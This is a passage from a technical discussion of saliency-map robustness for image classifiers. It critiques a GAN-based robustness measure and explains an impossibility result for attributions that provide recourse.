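The neighbors come from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of one photograph, so the generator learns to make near-copies. Each photograph needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image. An extra loss term is supposed to keep the logit within $\delta = 5$ of the original. As printed, the term is $|d - \delta|$ when $d < \delta$ and zero otherwise, where $d$ is the original logit minus the generated image's logit.

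That term doesn't match the definition:

| Logit difference d | Within the definition's limit? | Printed penalty | Penalty that would match, max(0, \|d\| − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | No | 25 | 15 |
| 0 | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | No | 0 | 15 |

The printed loss penalizes an image whose logit hasn't changed and stops penalizing once the logit has fallen by 5 or more, so it pushes the generator toward the limit but doesn't keep it from going past. *Rethinking Robustness* reports that the generated images did stay within 5, so the code may differ from the formula, or the other loss terms may have limited the drop. The $\rho$ limit isn't enforced either. The method relies on the copies to keep the images close, although the paper says that their Euclidean distances may not be small.

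A limit of 5 is also loose. In a two-class model, if the predicted class's logit leads by 6, lowering it by 5 cuts the probability from 0.998 to 0.73, and an accurate map might well change in response. Because the definition uses a raw logit, adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit would change which inputs count as similar without changing any prediction.

The experiments compared two networks on each of three datasets. The badly trained networks stopped after one or two passes through the training data.

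| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, well trained | 99.1% | 83.9% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, badly trained | 69.0% | 56.9% | 76.5% |

Output-similarity robustness ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the well-trained and the badly trained network, but an existing sensitivity score did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the sensitivity score ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. *Rethinking Robustness* takes the consistent ranking as a sign that output-similarity robustness measures the method rather than the network.

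The consistency of the ranking across both networks is weak evidence for this, since an alphabetical ranking would also be consistent. The stability of a gradient map depends on the model, as the evidence from robust models showed, so a correct ranking might have to differ between networks. The new score also placed SmoothGrad second for robustness, while a separate test gave it the lowest faithfulness.

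Low accuracy is also a poor proxy for low robustness. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy while making predictions harder to attack, and a network that has barely trained may respond only weakly to small changes. In the paper's own tests, the smallest change to selected features that caused a wrong label was much smaller for the well-trained networks, which suggests they were easier to fool. A better experiment would compare an ordinary network with a robust one of similar accuracy.

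### How much stability the purpose requires

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, and the noise matters more in some images than in others. Should the saliency map highlight the noise?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that how stable a saliency map should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model wants an exact trace from output to input, so the map should include the noise the model responds to, even if that noise's importance jumps between similar images. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it predicts needs the features that the model uses consistently, so they argue that the explanation should then be at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so. They therefore give no single ideal value for their Lipschitz estimate.

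An auditor may need both averaged and unaveraged saliency maps. If a model relies on a hospital's logo in only a few X-rays, a map that averages over many altered copies could blur out the evidence the auditor is looking for.

### Advice that has to jump

For some purposes, such as recourse (telling people what they could change to get a better decision), no attribution method can be stable everywhere. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it always points toward a change that the person can make and that improves the decision enough. If no such change exists, the definition allows any attribution.

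"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if it points to a change in the input that would sufficiently improve the person's outcome, whenever such a change is available to them. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. This holds for any measure of improvement that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. One condition is that the changes available to the person leave enough room to construct such a model.

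Their example of an automatic check on profile pictures shows why. The check squares the difference $x$ between the average brightness of the background and that of the person. Suppose it accepts a picture if $x^2 \ge 0.04$, so the two must differ by at least 0.2. Suppose also that the user can change $x$ by up to 0.3.

1. At $x = 0.15$, the user can reach 0.2 but not −0.2, so the attribution must be positive (make the background lighter).
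2. At $x = -0.15$, only −0.2 is within reach, so the attribution must be negative (make it darker).
3. A continuous attribution that is negative at −0.15 and positive at 0.15 must be zero somewhere in between.
4. At every point in between, the user can succeed in at least one direction, so an attribution of zero fails to give advice that exists.

The attribution therefore has to jump somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1, where both directions work, even though the model's output barely changes there. SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which is continuous but is zero at $x = 0$ and so gives no direction there. In an experiment with real photographs, Fokkema and colleagues found a rejected one for which LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all returned flat maps. Following any of those maps would have left the contrast unchanged.

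The theorem proves only that such models exist. If the inputs that get the desired decision form a convex set (a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set), advice to take the shortest route into the set is both useful and continuous. Linear classifiers meet this condition when users can change any feature, but adding even a quadratic feature can make the set non-convex.

Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should come first when the two goals conflict. They also suggest returning several options, such as "lighten or darken the background". In the example, that list would still change abruptly at $x = 0.1$, where darkening stops being an option, but lightening would remain valid on both sides. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves related limits on what attributions can do.

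### Reading the results together

Suppose an attack changes a saliency map more than noise or new random seeds do, but leaves the outputs fixed. The tester can then compare the result with attacks on other attribution methods for the same model, and with attacks on the same method for a smoother model of similar accuracy.

| Other methods, same model | Same method, smoother model | Likely explanation | Next check |
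|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The model's slopes change quickly, and this method measures slopes | Choose the method that answers the user's question |
| Steady | Changes | The method or its settings | Vary the reference, LIME's bins, and the choice between logit and log-probability |
| Change | Steady | The model | Remove the newly important features from both inputs and compare the effect on the output |
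| Change | Changes | The evidence in the input really changed, or two answers are almost equally good | Have people inspect the change, and look for near-ties between features |

The maximum of two features belongs in the first row of the table because its Shapley values are steady and its gradient stops flipping when you replace the maximum with an average. The rows offer guidance but not proof, since a weak attack can make any cell look steady.

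If the original attack fails to change the map, the tester still has to measure the map's infidelity, because a method that gives every input the same map would also pass. Low infidelity at several nearby inputs makes the result more useful, but only for the perturbation budget tested and the kinds of input change used to compute infidelity.
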